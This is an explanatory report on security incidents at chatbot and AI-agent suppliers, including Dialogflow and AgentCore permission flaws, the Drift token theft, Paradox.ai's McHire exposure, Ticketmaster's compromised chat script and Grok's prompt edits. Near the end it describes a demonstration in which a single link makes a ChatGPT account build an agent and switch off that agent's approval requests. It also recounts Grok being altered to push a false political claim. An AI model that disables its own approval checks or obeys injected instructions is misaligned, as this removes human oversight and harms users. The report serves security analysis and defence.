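The first involved webhooks, the web requests an agent sends to business systems. Google Cloud describes an option to make someone Webhook Admin for a single agent. Suppose the phone company gives a contractor that role for the billing agent alone. NVD's *CVE-2025-12952 Detail* (2025) explains that a person with this kind of permission could make a webhook authenticate with an access token from Dialogflow's service account. The contractor could then manage resources elsewhere in the project.

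Google rated the flaw 8.7 out of 10 (high), and NVD has not published its own score. A copy of the full record at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, credits the discovery to someone using the name "asterfiester". It also includes a December 2025 assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which lists no exploitation.

According to the official CVE record, Google fixed the flaw on its own servers in February 2025, and customers did not need to do anything. Google reserved the CVE number only on 10 November and published the record on 10 December, ten months after the fix.

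The record's only supporting link is to a 12 June 2025 entry in Google Cloud's *Dialogflow CX release notes*. In it, Google announces that webhooks and tools can no longer use the service account's access tokens, and says it emailed customers about this earlier in the year. The entry doesn't mention a vulnerability, and Google labeled it an announcement, though the same page has a "Security" label for other fixes.

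Google may have blocked new uses of these tokens in February and given existing customers until June to switch. If so, a webhook set up before February could have kept its access for four more months. Neither document settles this, so a company investigating suspicious activity from that spring should probably not rely on the February date.

The record is also unclear about the damage. It lists unexpected costs and exhausted resources for the "producer project", a term Unit 42 uses for Google's side of a service. But Google also scored the impact on confidentiality as high, which would suggest that an attacker could read sensitive data.

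The second flaw involved tools, which an agent uses to call other software. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Dialogflow Service Agent Token Leak and Abuse* describes how someone with permission to edit a tool could make it authenticate with the service account's ID token, a different kind of token that proves who is calling. That person could then run programs on two Google services, Cloud Functions and Cloud Run, without permission to run them.

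Tenable, a security firm, reported this on 10 June 2025, two days before Google announced the end of access tokens. That change closed one way of borrowing the service account but did not cover ID tokens. Those left another way open for four months, until Google marked Tenable's finding as fixed on 11 October.

Tenable's advisory describes the vulnerability as critical but gives it a risk rating of "Low". Google assigned it S1, near the top of its internal scale, and paid a bounty. The disagreement may be about how much the service account could do. Tenable writes that the account comes with broad permissions, but according to Google Cloud's *Dialogflow CX V3 API*, its ID tokens work on Cloud Functions and Cloud Run only after the customer has given the account a role there. The risk may have been small for a company that had never done so, but it could have been serious for one whose billing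 agent relied on those services.

### Who is responsible for an unsafe default

Amazon holds that customers are responsible for an agent's permissions. Under its security guidance, AWS secures the infrastructure and keeps the virtual machines apart, while the customer controls access. The default role granted only the permissions listed in its text, and customers could read it, replace it or supply their own from the start. On this view, a company that ran the role in production had misconfigured its own account.

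But Amazon's tool, not the company, created the role by default. Amazon's explicit warning came after Unit 42's report, so a developer who followed the tutorial in October 2025 could not reasonably be expected to know about it.

The CVE Program authorises many suppliers to assign CVE numbers to flaws in their own products, so the company that chose a default is often the first to decide whether it was a vulnerability. Under the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, assigners should normally treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, particularly if they cause surprising or poorly documented behaviour. Assigners may decide otherwise if a default is consistently well documented and widely known.

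By that standard, the AgentCore role seems to have been a vulnerability before Amazon added its warning. Amazon's argument is stronger now that the warning exists, though whether the danger is widely known is still debatable. The 2026 rules came too late for Unit 42's report, but the principle is older. Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules*, which discusses a 2024 revision, concluded that the program meant to include insecure cloud configurations and noted that many people strongly disagreed.

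A different flaw in Amazon's toolkit has a CVE number. releasealert.dev's *aws/bedrock-agentcore-starter-toolkit* lists a missing check on who owned a storage location, which could have let an outsider insert code while the toolkit was building an agent. A new version of the toolkit fixed that programming mistake. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* describes the default role as a design failure rather than a single bug that Amazon could patch. Either problem could let an attacker read a customer's conversations.

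Google's decisions are harder to reconcile. In the Dialogflow cases and in XM Cyber's, someone with permission to edit an agent could borrow a more powerful service account. Google fixed the Dialogflow cases but described the behavior XM Cyber reported as intended. One difference is that Vertex AI customers can substitute their own service account, whereas Dialogflow's tools and webhooks had no setting for this until 23 October 2025. Google may have considered itself responsible where customers had no good way to solve the problem. That would be a sensible way to decide who must fix it, but in both cases customers who don't know about an unsafe default need a warning.

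The choice also affects how quickly customers are safe. Google could fix Dialogflow for everyone on its own servers. Amazon's new warning did not change the roles customers were already using, and Amazon could not easily have narrowed those roles without breaking agents that depended on them. A role that the toolkit created in 2025 may therefore still have all its wildcards, and its owner has to find it. Owners can search for role names that begin with "AmazonBedrockAgentCoreSDKRuntime".

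## Salesloft Drift and Paradox.ai: intrusions and exposed accounts at chatbot suppliers

The weaknesses at Google and Amazon let one agent endanger others in the same project or account. A compromise at a chatbot supplier can reach much further, because the supplier may hold data and credentials for every company that uses its bot. In August 2025, intruders used access tokens stolen from Salesloft, which makes a sales chatbot named Drift, to copy data from hundreds of companies. At Paradox.ai, whose chatbot screens McDonald's job applicants, researchers found a way to read other people's chats. Around the same time, malware stole passwords from one of Paradox.ai's developers.

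### Why Drift held keys to its customers' records

Drift is a chatbot that companies use on their websites to turn visitors into buyers. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used it to let anyone on its site contact the company (Cloudflare, 2025). Companies connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records and often support requests, to pass these enquiries to their sales staff.

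Suppose the phone company installs Drift. An administrator or another user with enough privileges has to approve the connection, according to the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025). The outside application then uses an access token, called an OAuth token, whenever it needs a record. The administrator will probably forget about the connection within a month.

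Salesloft held the tokens in its own cloud environment. A thief who got in could take the phone company's token, along with those of other customers, and use it to read the company's Salesforce records without attacking the company itself. Jared Atkinson, technology chief of the security firm SpecterOps, argues in *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) that customers had extended their trust to Salesloft's cloud, although most of them probably thought they had just added an approved app.

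The damage depended on what each token gave access to. Visitors to Cloudflare's site used Drift to ask questions, but Drift's token also gave access to the text of Cloudflare's support cases. Sophos (2025), a security firm, had installed Drift without connecting it to Salesforce, and says this significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data.

### From a GitHub account to hundreds of Salesforce accounts

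Salesloft hired Mandiant to investigate and published the findings on its security page, now Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. The earliest suspicious activity dates from 22 March 2025. The intruders had access until June to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where developers store and edit code. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are jobs that GitHub runs automatically. They also explored the systems behind Drift and Salesloft's main sales product, though Mandiant found only limited reconnaissance in the main product.

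The intruders then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens that linked Drift to customers' other software. Salesloft has not given a date for this step. Krebs on Security (2025), journalist Brian Krebs's site, reported that the tokens gave access to hundreds of online services besides Salesforce, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported for Google that the intruders exported large volumes of data from Drift customers' Salesforce accounts from 8 August, or possibly earlier, until at least 18 August. On 9 August they also used tokens for an integration named Drift Email to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They could open only the accounts connected to Drift, not those of colleagues.

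Cloudflare published an unusually detailed report on its own breach. The intruders first logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August. Over the next few days they counted records, studied how support staff handled cases and checked how much data they could request. On 17 August they copied the text of the support cases, but not the attachments, in just over three minutes. They then deleted the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

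Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift and Salesforce but did not mention the token theft, as Krebs on Security pointed out. Cloudflare did not learn that it was a victim until 23 August.

The notice also wrongly assured customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that they were unaffected. On 28 August Google advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Customers who relied on Salesloft's first notice might have left tokens for other services active during the eight days before Google's warning.

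Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and restored it on 16 September. Mandiant also dates the end of the intrusion to 5 September, so the intruders may have kept some access to Drift's systems for two weeks after their Salesforce tokens stopped working. Mandiant's published summary does not describe what, if anything, they did in that time.

### How the intruders got into GitHub

In its first detailed account, on 6 September 2025, Salesloft did not explain how the intruders had entered GitHub. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* listed other unanswered questions, including how the intruders had reached the Amazon environment and why Salesloft stored the tokens there.

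Mandiant finished its investigation on 30 September and explained part of how the intrusion happened. The intruders had used Salesloft's personal access tokens for GitHub, which let a program act through a developer's account, to search for secrets. They copied code and environment variables, the settings that a program reads when it runs, which often include passwords and keys.

Mandiant did not explain how the intruders obtained the personal access tokens. Malware on a developer's laptop could have exposed them, or somebody could have left a token in a shared file. The published findings give no reason to prefer either explanation. During the clean-up, Salesloft stopped allowing access to its GitHub account through personal access tokens or by outside collaborators, which was sensible whatever the original cause.

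How the attacker got from GitHub to Amazon is easier to guess. Atkinson writes that Salesloft's stored code contained Amazon access keys, though he warns that he has filled some gaps in the public record with informed speculation. His explanation fits Mandiant's findings, since the clean-up included replacing secrets found in code.

According to TechRadar, people claiming to be the attackers said they found the Drift tokens by scanning Salesloft's code, whereas Salesloft says the intruders took them from Drift's Amazon environment. In both versions, the intruders first gained access to the developers' code. Having a copy of a program's code doesn't necessarily give someone control of the program, but it may if the developers stored the program's keys with the code.

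### Confirmed victims and estimates

By early September 2025, 22 companies had confirmed that the attack affected them, according to The Hacker News. In The Record's *Salesloft*, Austin Larsen of Google's threat intelligence group says the theft of Drift's Salesforce tokens had at least 700 victims.

These figures are compatible because twenty-two is only the number of companies that had come forward by a certain week, and most companies have little reason to announce a breach if they can avoid it. The early list included many security firms, which are probably quicker than most to investigate and publish. Among them were Palo Alto Networks and Tenable, whose researchers found some of the flaws in Google's and Amazon's agent platforms.

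Google was well placed to estimate the number of victims, because its researchers had tracked the attackers and Mandiant, which it owns, was investigating at Salesloft. But Larsen did not explain how he arrived at 700 or say how much each victim had lost. He said the number of potential victims was larger, since any service connected to Drift might have been open to the intruders. Salesloft advertises more than 5,000 customers, but that figure covers all its products.

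People claiming to be the attackers said they had taken 1.5 billion records from 760 companies. Larsen's figure was already public by then, so their count of companies does little to corroborate it. A "record" here is an entry in a Salesforce table, not a person. In the first days after the disclosure, Larsen had told Krebs on Security that no compelling evidence linked the theft to ShinyHunters, an extortion group whose name came up repeatedly. The people claiming credit seemed to him to be repeating public reports.

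### Credentials in support records

Larsen and colleagues concluded that the intruders mainly wanted credentials. After copying the Salesforce data, the intruders searched it for passwords, Amazon access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service.

Support records are a good place to look for credentials, because customers may paste a log or a settings file into a support request without noticing that it contains a key. Cloudflare does not ask its customers for credentials in support cases, but it found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. It replaced all of them and saw no sign of misuse.

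A stolen credential of this kind can also expose a company that never used Drift. On 9 August, three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the intruders tried a token that supposedly belonged to one of Cloudflare's customers, but it was invalid. Cloudflare does not know where the token came from, but thinks it could have been in data stolen from another company.

In January 2026, after Salesloft had repaired Drift, the food delivery company Grubhub confirmed a data breach and extortion demands. According to IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026), the news site BleepingComputer found that the attackers had used data from the Drift thefts, and its sources named ShinyHunters as the extortionists. If so, the group had obtained some of the stolen data, though it may not have stolen it. Cory Michal, of the security firm AppOmni, told IT Brew that cancelling Drift's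 tokens had closed only the original route. Other secrets in the stolen records keep working until each customer replaces them.

No published account describes the intruders using Drift to phish anyone. They used the chatbot's connections and apparently left its conversations alone. Mandiant does not say whether they could change Drift's live code, so it is unclear whether they could have interfered with those conversations. If they could change the code, the risk to website visitors was serious, because companies had installed a snippet that loaded Drift into their pages. Attackers had already used altered chat code from another supplier, Inbenta, to steal customers' details on Ticketmaster's website.

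### A similar theft at Klue

In June 2026, attackers did change the code of a supplier, Klue. Klue sells market intelligence, not chatbots, but its software also connects to customers' Salesforce accounts. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) describes the attack, drawing on a report by Huntress, a security firm and one of the victims.

The attackers got in on 11 June with an old credential that Klue had created for an abandoned prototype. They pushed an update to Klue's software that collected customers' access tokens, and used the tokens to copy sales records. Klue removed the code and alerted its customers on 13 June, but didn't say which of them the theft had affected. Huntress staff began receiving extortion emails three days later. By 22 June, at least five security firms had confirmed that they were victims, according to *Klue Breach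 Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026).

Huntress lost business contacts and price quotes, but no passwords or card details. The update is worrying for chatbot customers because the attackers were able to change a program that many companies trusted. They used it to collect tokens, but the same access at a chatbot supplier might have let them rewrite the bot's messages.

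Mandiant describes a wider pattern in which attackers steal keys and personal access tokens from a software company and use them to enter its customers' systems. A customer can limit the harm by giving each connection few permissions and short-lived tokens, but it can do little about an old credential that its supplier has forgotten.

### Olivia and the password 123456

Paradox.ai had also forgotten an old account. Its chatbot, Olivia, screens applicants on McHire, a recruitment site used by 90% of McDonald's franchisees. In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined the site after seeing complaints on Reddit that Olivia gave nonsensical answers. They describe their findings in *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, published on ian.sh.

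The researchers started by applying for a job. Olivia took their contact details, asked which shifts they could work and sent them to a personality test. They tried prompt injection, but it failed, apparently because Olivia could give only preset replies. This restriction makes a chatbot hard to manipulate through conversation, but it did not protect the records behind Olivia.

Restaurant owners log in on a separate page to review applicants. The page directed them to McDonald's own login system but also had a smaller link for Paradox.ai's staff. Carroll and Curry followed that link, entered 123456 as both username and password, and gained administrator access to a test restaurant whose only employees worked for Paradox.ai.

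This access was embarrassing for Paradox.ai but fairly harmless by itself. It showed the researchers that a restaurant's managers could follow applicants' conversations with Olivia live and step in at certain stages.

A second flaw exposed real applicants' data. McHire gave each chat a number, and when the restaurant's page requested a chat by its number, the server did not check whether that restaurant was allowed to see it. When the researchers requested a number other than their own, they received a stranger's name, email address, phone number, address and application history.

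It also included an access token that would have let them log in to the site as the applicant and read the original chat. Gal Diskin of the security firm Delinea said in Communications of the ACM's *You Deserve Some Cybersecurity Today* that someone could have used such tokens to impersonate applicants. An intruder might then have answered a restaurant's questions in an applicant's name, though nobody is known to have done so.

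Carroll and Curry reported both problems on the afternoon of 30 June. The password stopped working within two hours, and Paradox.ai confirmed the following evening that it had fixed everything. The two had difficulty finding someone to tell, because the company published no contact for security reports. It has since added one.

### What the 64 million figure counts

The researchers wrote that they could have retrieved the personal data of more than 64 million applicants, though they did not download that many records. The figure appears to come from the numbering of the chats, since their own test application was numbered about 64,185,742.

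According to Paradox.ai's *Responsible Security Update* (2025), security researchers downloaded seven chat records, five of which contained the names, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses of applicants in the United States. The company says that the exposed system held no Social Security numbers in readable form, and that most of its chat records were not tied to an applicant and contained no personal information.

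If Paradox.ai is right, fewer than half of the 64 million records (at most about 32 million) contained an applicant's details. The number of people would be lower still, since some must have applied more than once. It is therefore fair to say that the flaw exposed 64 million records, but probably not that it exposed 64 million applicants. Paradox.ai did not publish its own count, which could have settled the matter.

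The company also stressed that these were chat interactions, not job applications. The distinction would mean little to an applicant, because Olivia collected contact details and working hours in the chat.

Paradox.ai is confident that nobody except the researchers had entered the test account, which had been unused since 2019. But Carroll and Curry say that anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have exploited the second flaw. A dishonest restaurant manager, for instance, would not have needed the test account, so that account's login history cannot rule out earlier misuse. In its statement, Paradox.ai does not mention searching for suspicious requests from other accounts.

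Tony Smales of the consultancy ThinOps told Communications of the ACM that Paradox.ai was primarily responsible for the old test account, which it had created and left in place. He thought McDonald's should still have demanded proof that no default passwords remained before the site opened. McDonald's could not have caught the problem through its own login system, because the account was outside that system.

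### Malware on a developer's computer

Paradox.ai presented the test account as an isolated problem. A week later, Krebs on Security (2025) reported that malware had stolen passwords from a Paradox.ai developer in Vietnam who had administrator access. Krebs found the passwords in data that breach-tracking services had gathered from criminal sources. No published evidence connects the infection to Carroll and Curry's work.

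The malware, Nexus Stealer, copies saved passwords and whatever the victim types into web forms. It stole hundreds of passwords, many of them slight variations of one another. The stolen passwords showed that the developer had at some point used the same seven-digit password for the Paradox.ai accounts of several large clients, including Lockheed Martin and Pepsi.

The malware also took his credentials for Okta, which Paradox.ai's staff use to log in to their work systems, and for Atlassian, which developers use to manage projects. It also took login cookies, which browsers store to keep users logged in. A thief who copies a cookie can sometimes skip both the password and the second login step. The cookies were set to expire in December 2025, although a service can cancel a cookie earlier if the theft is discovered.

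Paradox.ai confirmed the infection and said it had learned of the theft soon afterwards. It said that few of the passwords still worked, and that most were on the device only because the developer had moved them from an old computer. It also said that since 2020 it had required its partners to log in through a central system with a second check. This reply is reasonable for the client passwords, but less so for the Okta account. Its password ended in 202506, which suggests that the developer had set it that same month.

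Krebs does not report that anyone used the credentials to enter Paradox.ai's systems or change a client's chatbot, and it is unclear what the client accounts would have allowed an intruder to do. But an administrator's login at a supplier is what an intruder would need to tamper with several companies' bots at once, and someone had apparently offered remote access to the infected device for sale. The clients would not have seen the theft, because it happened on a contractor's or employee's own computer in another country.

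Similar malware had already infected the device of another Paradox.ai employee in Vietnam at the end of 2024 and stolen his GitHub credentials. The Drift intrusion began with the same kind of access.

Paradox.ai passed two recognised security audits in 2019, the same year someone last used the test account. The company told Krebs on Security that its contractors did not have to meet its internal standards at the time, and that this had since changed. A client relying on the audit certificates would have had no way to know about the exception.

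### Tokens, stored chats and live conversations as targets

Access tokens were an excellent target for the Drift intruders because one theft from Salesloft opened the records of hundreds of companies, and the intruders did not have to fool any of those companies' staff or customers. But the issuer of a stolen token can cancel it. Once Salesloft and Salesforce knew about the theft, they shut the intruders out of every customer's Salesforce account on the same day.

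A stolen chat can still help a scammer after the victim changes her password. Someone who has read a job applicant's conversation with Olivia would know which McDonald's she applied to and that she can work only evenings. He could call her, pose as the restaurant's manager and ask for bank details to set up her pay. Cloudflare expects the Drift thieves to use information from its support cases in much the same way, to attack particular customers.

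An attacker who controls the bot can ask customers for information that the stored chats lack, but must wait for each customer to arrive and then convince them. A complaint from any customer could end the scheme. The attackers who stole Cloudflare's support cases copied them in three minutes, which may be why nobody tampered with Drift's messages.

An attacker with a token for the company's records still can't use it to get information that the company doesn't store in readable form, such as a customer's current password or the one-time code on her phone. The attacker has to get these from the customer.

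## Ticketmaster and Inbenta: altered chatbot code that collected card details

Attackers can also take information from customers without asking for it. In 2018, seven years before the Drift thefts, attackers altered chatbot code that the supplier Inbenta ran for Ticketmaster and used it to copy the card details that buyers typed into the payment page. Banks traced fraud to the attack. The most detailed public account is the UK Information Commissioner's Office's *Penalty Notice* (2020), in which the data protection regulator fined Ticketmaster £1.25 million.

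### How a chat script could read the payment form

Inbenta's bot was much simpler than a current agent. It analysed a customer's question and found a matching help article without using a language model. Ticketmaster added the bot to a page using a snippet of code that loaded a script (a small program) from Inbenta's server, and never held its own copy of the script.

A browser normally gives a script loaded this way the same access to the page as the website's own code. The script needs some of that access to draw the chat window and respond to clicks, but the browser doesn't confine it to that window. The security firm Rapid7 (2018) explained that Ticketmaster had in effect given its chat supplier access to everything on the page, including card transactions.

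The attackers got into Inbenta's servers and added their own code to the script. Whenever a customer submitted a form, the code sent a copy to the attackers. On the payment page, this included the customer's name, card number, expiry date and security code. Ticketmaster told the regulator that the code could also capture usernames and passwords.

Customers were already entering these details in Ticketmaster's own form, so the bot didn't have to make an unusual request that might have raised suspicion. The bot ran by default on some pages, where customers were equally exposed whether or not they opened the chat window.

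Browsers fetched the script directly from Inbenta, so the attackers did not need to get into Ticketmaster's systems. A change at Inbenta reached ticket buyers without anyone at Ticketmaster approving or seeing it.

The penalty notice doesn't explain how the attackers got into Inbenta. RiskIQ (2018), a security firm, attributed the theft to Magecart, a group that had planted card-stealing code on more than 800 online shops, often through their suppliers.

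More is public about a similar attack on Delta Air Lines' chat supplier, 247.ai. According to Delta Air Lines' *Notice of Data Breach* (2018), malicious code in the supplier's software could read card details that customers typed on delta.com between 26 September and 12 October 2017. Bloomberg Law's *Delta Air Lines Sues Tech Company Over 2017 Customer Data Breach* (2019) reports that up to 825,000 customers may have been affected. Skift's *Delta Sues Chatbot Vendor Faulted for Data Breach* (2019) describes an intruder who used an employee's login, which had no second check, to change the chatbot's source code. This account comes from Delta's side of the lawsuit, so it needs some caution, but if it is right, one login at a supplier was enough to make a chatbot collect card details.

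### The warnings from banks and customers

The regulator dates the alteration of Inbenta's script to 10 February 2018, but it may have started earlier on some sites. SecurityBrief UK reported that RiskIQ had found that the card-stealing code was on Ticketmaster's Irish, Turkish and New Zealand sites as early as December 2017.

The first clear warning came from Monzo, a British bank. On 6 April about 50 of its customers reported fraud. Monzo reports in *Protecting customers from the Ticketmaster breach* (2018) that 70% of them had used their cards at Ticketmaster since December, compared with 0.8% of all its customers. At first Monzo could reach only Ticketmaster's customer service team, but the two companies' security staff met on 12 April.

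Four days later Monzo produced better evidence. On 7 March a customer had mistyped her card's expiry date on Ticketmaster's site, and the payment failed. On 12 March someone tried to use the same card elsewhere with the same wrong date. A thief who had copied the card in a shop or stolen its details from a bank would have had the right date, so the wrong one almost certainly came from what the customer typed at Ticketmaster.

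Ticketmaster told Monzo on 19 April that it had found no evidence of a breach and that no other bank was reporting the same pattern. The same day, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reported suspected fraud on 198 accounts, all used at Ticketmaster. Barclays, Mastercard and American Express raised similar concerns within about a week. Monzo had meanwhile begun replacing 6,000 cards, and fraud on its customers' accounts fell sharply.

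In early May, Ticketmaster hired four forensic firms to investigate the Australian fraud. Its instructions at first covered only Microsoft Windows systems, which left out scripts on web pages.

On 6 May a Twitter user identified the cause, telling Ticketmaster's New Zealand account that the chatbot contained malicious code. Ticketmaster replied three days later that "this is not a virus, it's the help widget". The user explained that Inbenta was serving the script from two servers, and that the copy on one had an extra line that passed data to an outside website. On 10 May Visa separately suggested malicious content from a third party as a possible cause.

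Ticketmaster then asked Inbenta about the code. Inbenta said on 15 May that it had fixed the problem, which it blamed on a bad deployment. The code was back a week later, and Inbenta then blamed an outdated version of the bot. On 6 June it dismissed an antivirus warning about the site as a mistake. By then Ticketmaster staff had written that, in the worst case, attackers had hacked Inbenta and were sending malicious code to customers.

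The forensic firms searched 117 terabytes of data and reported on 8 June that they had found no malware. According to Ticketmaster, the firms advised the company to stop looking. The malicious file was on Inbenta's servers, so a search of Ticketmaster's data could easily have missed it.

On the evening of 22 June, Barclaycard reported about 37,000 cases of known fraud. The next day Ticketmaster made a payment on its own site and saw that some of the data was going to an unfamiliar foreign address. It switched off the chatbot that day, except in France, where it did so a day later.

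The Information Commissioner's Office says Ticketmaster took about nine weeks from Monzo's warning to run this test. The delay was slightly over ten weeks if counted from the meeting on 12 April. The test didn't require Inbenta's cooperation or the ability to read its code. A single test payment in April might have missed the theft, because the browser could have received the clean copy of the script, but a few dozen would probably have revealed it.

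### The number of customers and cards

Ticketmaster warned 9.4 million customers in Europe, about 1.5 million of them in the UK, that they might have been affected. It wrote to everyone who had bought or tried to buy tickets between 10 February and 23 June. It later told the regulator that the attack had exposed fewer people than it first thought, but could not say how many were affected in the four weeks that the fine covered.

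The figures for misused cards are far smaller. Barclays told the regulator that the details of around 60,000 cards had been compromised. In its announcement, the regulator said more specifically that these cards had been subject to "known fraud", according to SCL's *ICO fines Ticketmaster UK Limited £1.25million for data breach* (2020). Bird & Bird's *Analysis of Information Commissioner's £1.25 million fine for Ticketmaster personal data breach* gives a total of 66,000 compromised cards, apparently by adding Monzo's 6,000. But Monzo replaced those cards as a precaution, and most of them may never have been misused.

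The 60,000 is one bank's count, so the total across all banks was probably higher, but some of those cardholders would have suffered fraud anyway. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia separately identified 1,756 Mastercard users who had bought from Ticketmaster's Australian site and then suffered fraud.

### Whose fault was it?

Ticketmaster blamed the criminals first and Inbenta second. Inbenta had promised in its contract to keep its software free of malware. Ticketmaster also said Inbenta had known of a possible compromise by 20 February and had given Ticketmaster false assurances in May and June. It called the attack novel and argued that a company can rarely see changes to a script hosted on a supplier's servers when the supplier makes them.

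Inbenta's chief executive, Jordi Torras, gave a different account, published by Tech Monitor (2018). He said Inbenta had customised the script for Ticketmaster, which then put it on the payment page without telling Inbenta. He said Inbenta would have advised against this if it had known. Inbenta also said it could not monitor which pages its customers put its scripts on.

Ticketmaster gave the regulator emails showing that Inbenta probably knew the bot would appear on the payment page. But the regulator decided that this made no real difference, because Ticketmaster controlled the page and had to protect it either way. The GDPR, the European data protection law, places that duty on the company that decides why and how to use people's data.

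The regulator faulted Ticketmaster mainly for choosing to put the bot on a payment page, where customers didn't need it to buy tickets. Ticketmaster had done no formal risk assessment before adding it, although its own coding guidelines required a security assessment. It had vetted Inbenta's security in 2013 and did not complete another check until 2018, when the theft was already under way.

The regulator cited a dozen publications from 2014 onwards to show that the attack was foreseeable. Some are weak evidence of what a large company ought to know, such as an exchange on a programmers' question-and-answer site. Others describe attacks close to what happened. A 2014 article about a bank's website warned that an attacker could send an altered script to selected customers while the bank's own staff received the original.

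The regulator also refused to treat the contract as a substitute for technical protection. It named several measures that Ticketmaster could have used:

- With subresource integrity, the page carries a fingerprint of the approved script, and the browser refuses to run a script that doesn't match.
- A content security policy limits the addresses from which a page can load code and to which it can send data.
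- An iframe puts the chatbot in a separate page inside the main one, so that it can't read the payment form. This works only if none of the supplier's code runs outside the frame.
- Local hosting means keeping the script on the company's own servers, where the supplier can't change it unannounced.

Ticketmaster objected that a fingerprint would need updating every time Inbenta changed the script. This is a drawback, because the browser would block legitimate changes until the fingerprint was updated. But Ticketmaster didn't know how often Inbenta made changes, so it could not show that the drawback was too great. It could also have avoided the problem by leaving the bot off the payment page. After the breach, it removed every outside script from that page except one for Google Analytics.

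The regulator is less convincing on Inbenta's part in the delay. It found that Inbenta's inaccurate answers had "minimal causal relevance" because other people had told Ticketmaster about the malicious code. Ticketmaster should have checked for itself, but it would presumably have removed the script weeks earlier if Inbenta had answered accurately in May.

### The fine, the appeal and the settlements

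The regulator proposed a fine of £1.5 million, then reduced it by £250,000 because the pandemic had stopped most live events. The final fine was about 1.2% of Ticketmaster UK's 2018 turnover. It covers only the period from 25 May 2018, when the GDPR took effect, which leaves out nearly 15 of the roughly 19 weeks of the breach.

Ticketmaster appealed, and in April 2021 a tribunal paused the appeal to wait for a High Court claim by 795 customers, in which Ticketmaster and Inbenta were also making claims against each other. According to *‘Stayin’ Appeals’ by the FTTGees*, a post on the legal blog Panopticon, the tribunal thought it important that the High Court would hear both companies' accounts, since Inbenta was not part of the appeal.

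The High Court never ruled on them. Ticketmaster settled with the customers, by then more than 1,000, in February 2022 on confidential terms and without accepting liability, as Clark reported in *Ticketmaster settles UK data breach class action lawsuit* (2022). By early April it had also settled with Inbenta, according to Clark's *Ticketmaster settles with contractor Inbenta in UK data-breach case* (2022). It then dropped its appeal and paid the full £1.25 million fine, according to Decision Marketing's *Ticketmaster drops GDPR appeal and pays £1.25m fine*. No court reviewed the regulator's reasoning or decided how to divide the blame between the two companies.

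Suppliers can also face fines and lawsuits. The GDPR's security duty applies to companies that handle data on a client's behalf, and the same regulator later fined a software company, Advanced Computer Software Group, just over £3 million, according to SCL's *ICO Annual Report 2024-25*. In the United States, customers of Delta and three retailers sued 247.ai, and Bloomberg Law (2022) reported that a judge had approved a settlement covering nearly 400,000 people.

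### Chat scripts and today's agents

Dialogflow CX Messenger and Drift also rely on a supplier's script, and the browser runs it the same way whether or not a language model writes the replies. Anyone who altered one of these scripts could read the forms on any page where it runs without isolation, so the case for keeping chat off payment and login pages is as strong as it was in 2018.

Permission to edit a chatbot agent doesn't usually include permission to change the script that runs the chat window on a web page. On Dialogflow, only Google can change that script. An intruder with a developer's login could therefore read the conversation and ask for a card number, but could not copy one from a payment form on the same page.

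The regulator's technical measures would do little against that intruder. The script's fingerprint would still match, because the attacker has changed the agent's replies, not the script. A test payment like Ticketmaster's would probably show nothing either, because the copying in the Rogue Agent demonstration took place on Google's servers, whereas the Ticketmaster theft took place in the browser, where the company could see it.

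An agent's replies are also much more useful to an attacker than those of Inbenta's bot, which could only point customers to help articles.

The regulator's reasoning on responsibility would probably extend to agents, since the company still decides where the bot appears and which systems it can use. A company might argue that it could not have foreseen an attack through an agent's edit rights. Ticketmaster made a similar argument and lost, but in that case the regulator could cite years of warnings about outside scripts. Warnings about edit rights are more recent, though a company would find it harder to claim ignorance now that Varonis and Unit 42 have published their demonstrations.

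## Grok and ChatGPT Workspace Agents: changes that escaped approval

Ticketmaster had no chance to approve the change to Inbenta's script. Some companies have approval steps for their chatbots, but people can get around them. In May 2025 someone changed the instructions of Grok, xAI's live public chatbot, without going through the company's review. In 2026 researchers at the security firm Zenity showed in a demonstration attack that a single link could make an employee's ChatGPT account build a new agent and switch off that agent's requests for approval.

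### An edit that nobody else approved

Users of the social network X can ask Grok a question by tagging it in a post, and it often replies in public. Its developers steer it partly through a system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation.

In February 2025 an xAI employee added an instruction telling Grok to ignore any source that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said the employee thought the change would help and hadn't asked anyone at the company to confirm it, Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. Babuschkin said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk was not involved.

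Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that users discovered the instruction by asking Grok who spread the most misinformation and then asking to see its "thought process", and that xAI removed the instruction after they pointed it out. Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should, because xAI deliberately let users see Grok's prompts.

He had a point about detection, since most companies hide their prompts and would have had no such help. But one employee had changed what a public chatbot told its users, and the users rather than the company caught it. The employee's background and grasp of the company's culture don't explain much either, because an intruder with the same login could have made the same edit.

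### How the May change got past review

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody altered the prompt of the Grok bot on X to make it give "a specific response on a political topic", according to the xAI statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, video games and the name of a streaming service. According to Czopek's article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, there is no evidence that South Africa has sponsored or organised killings of white farmers.

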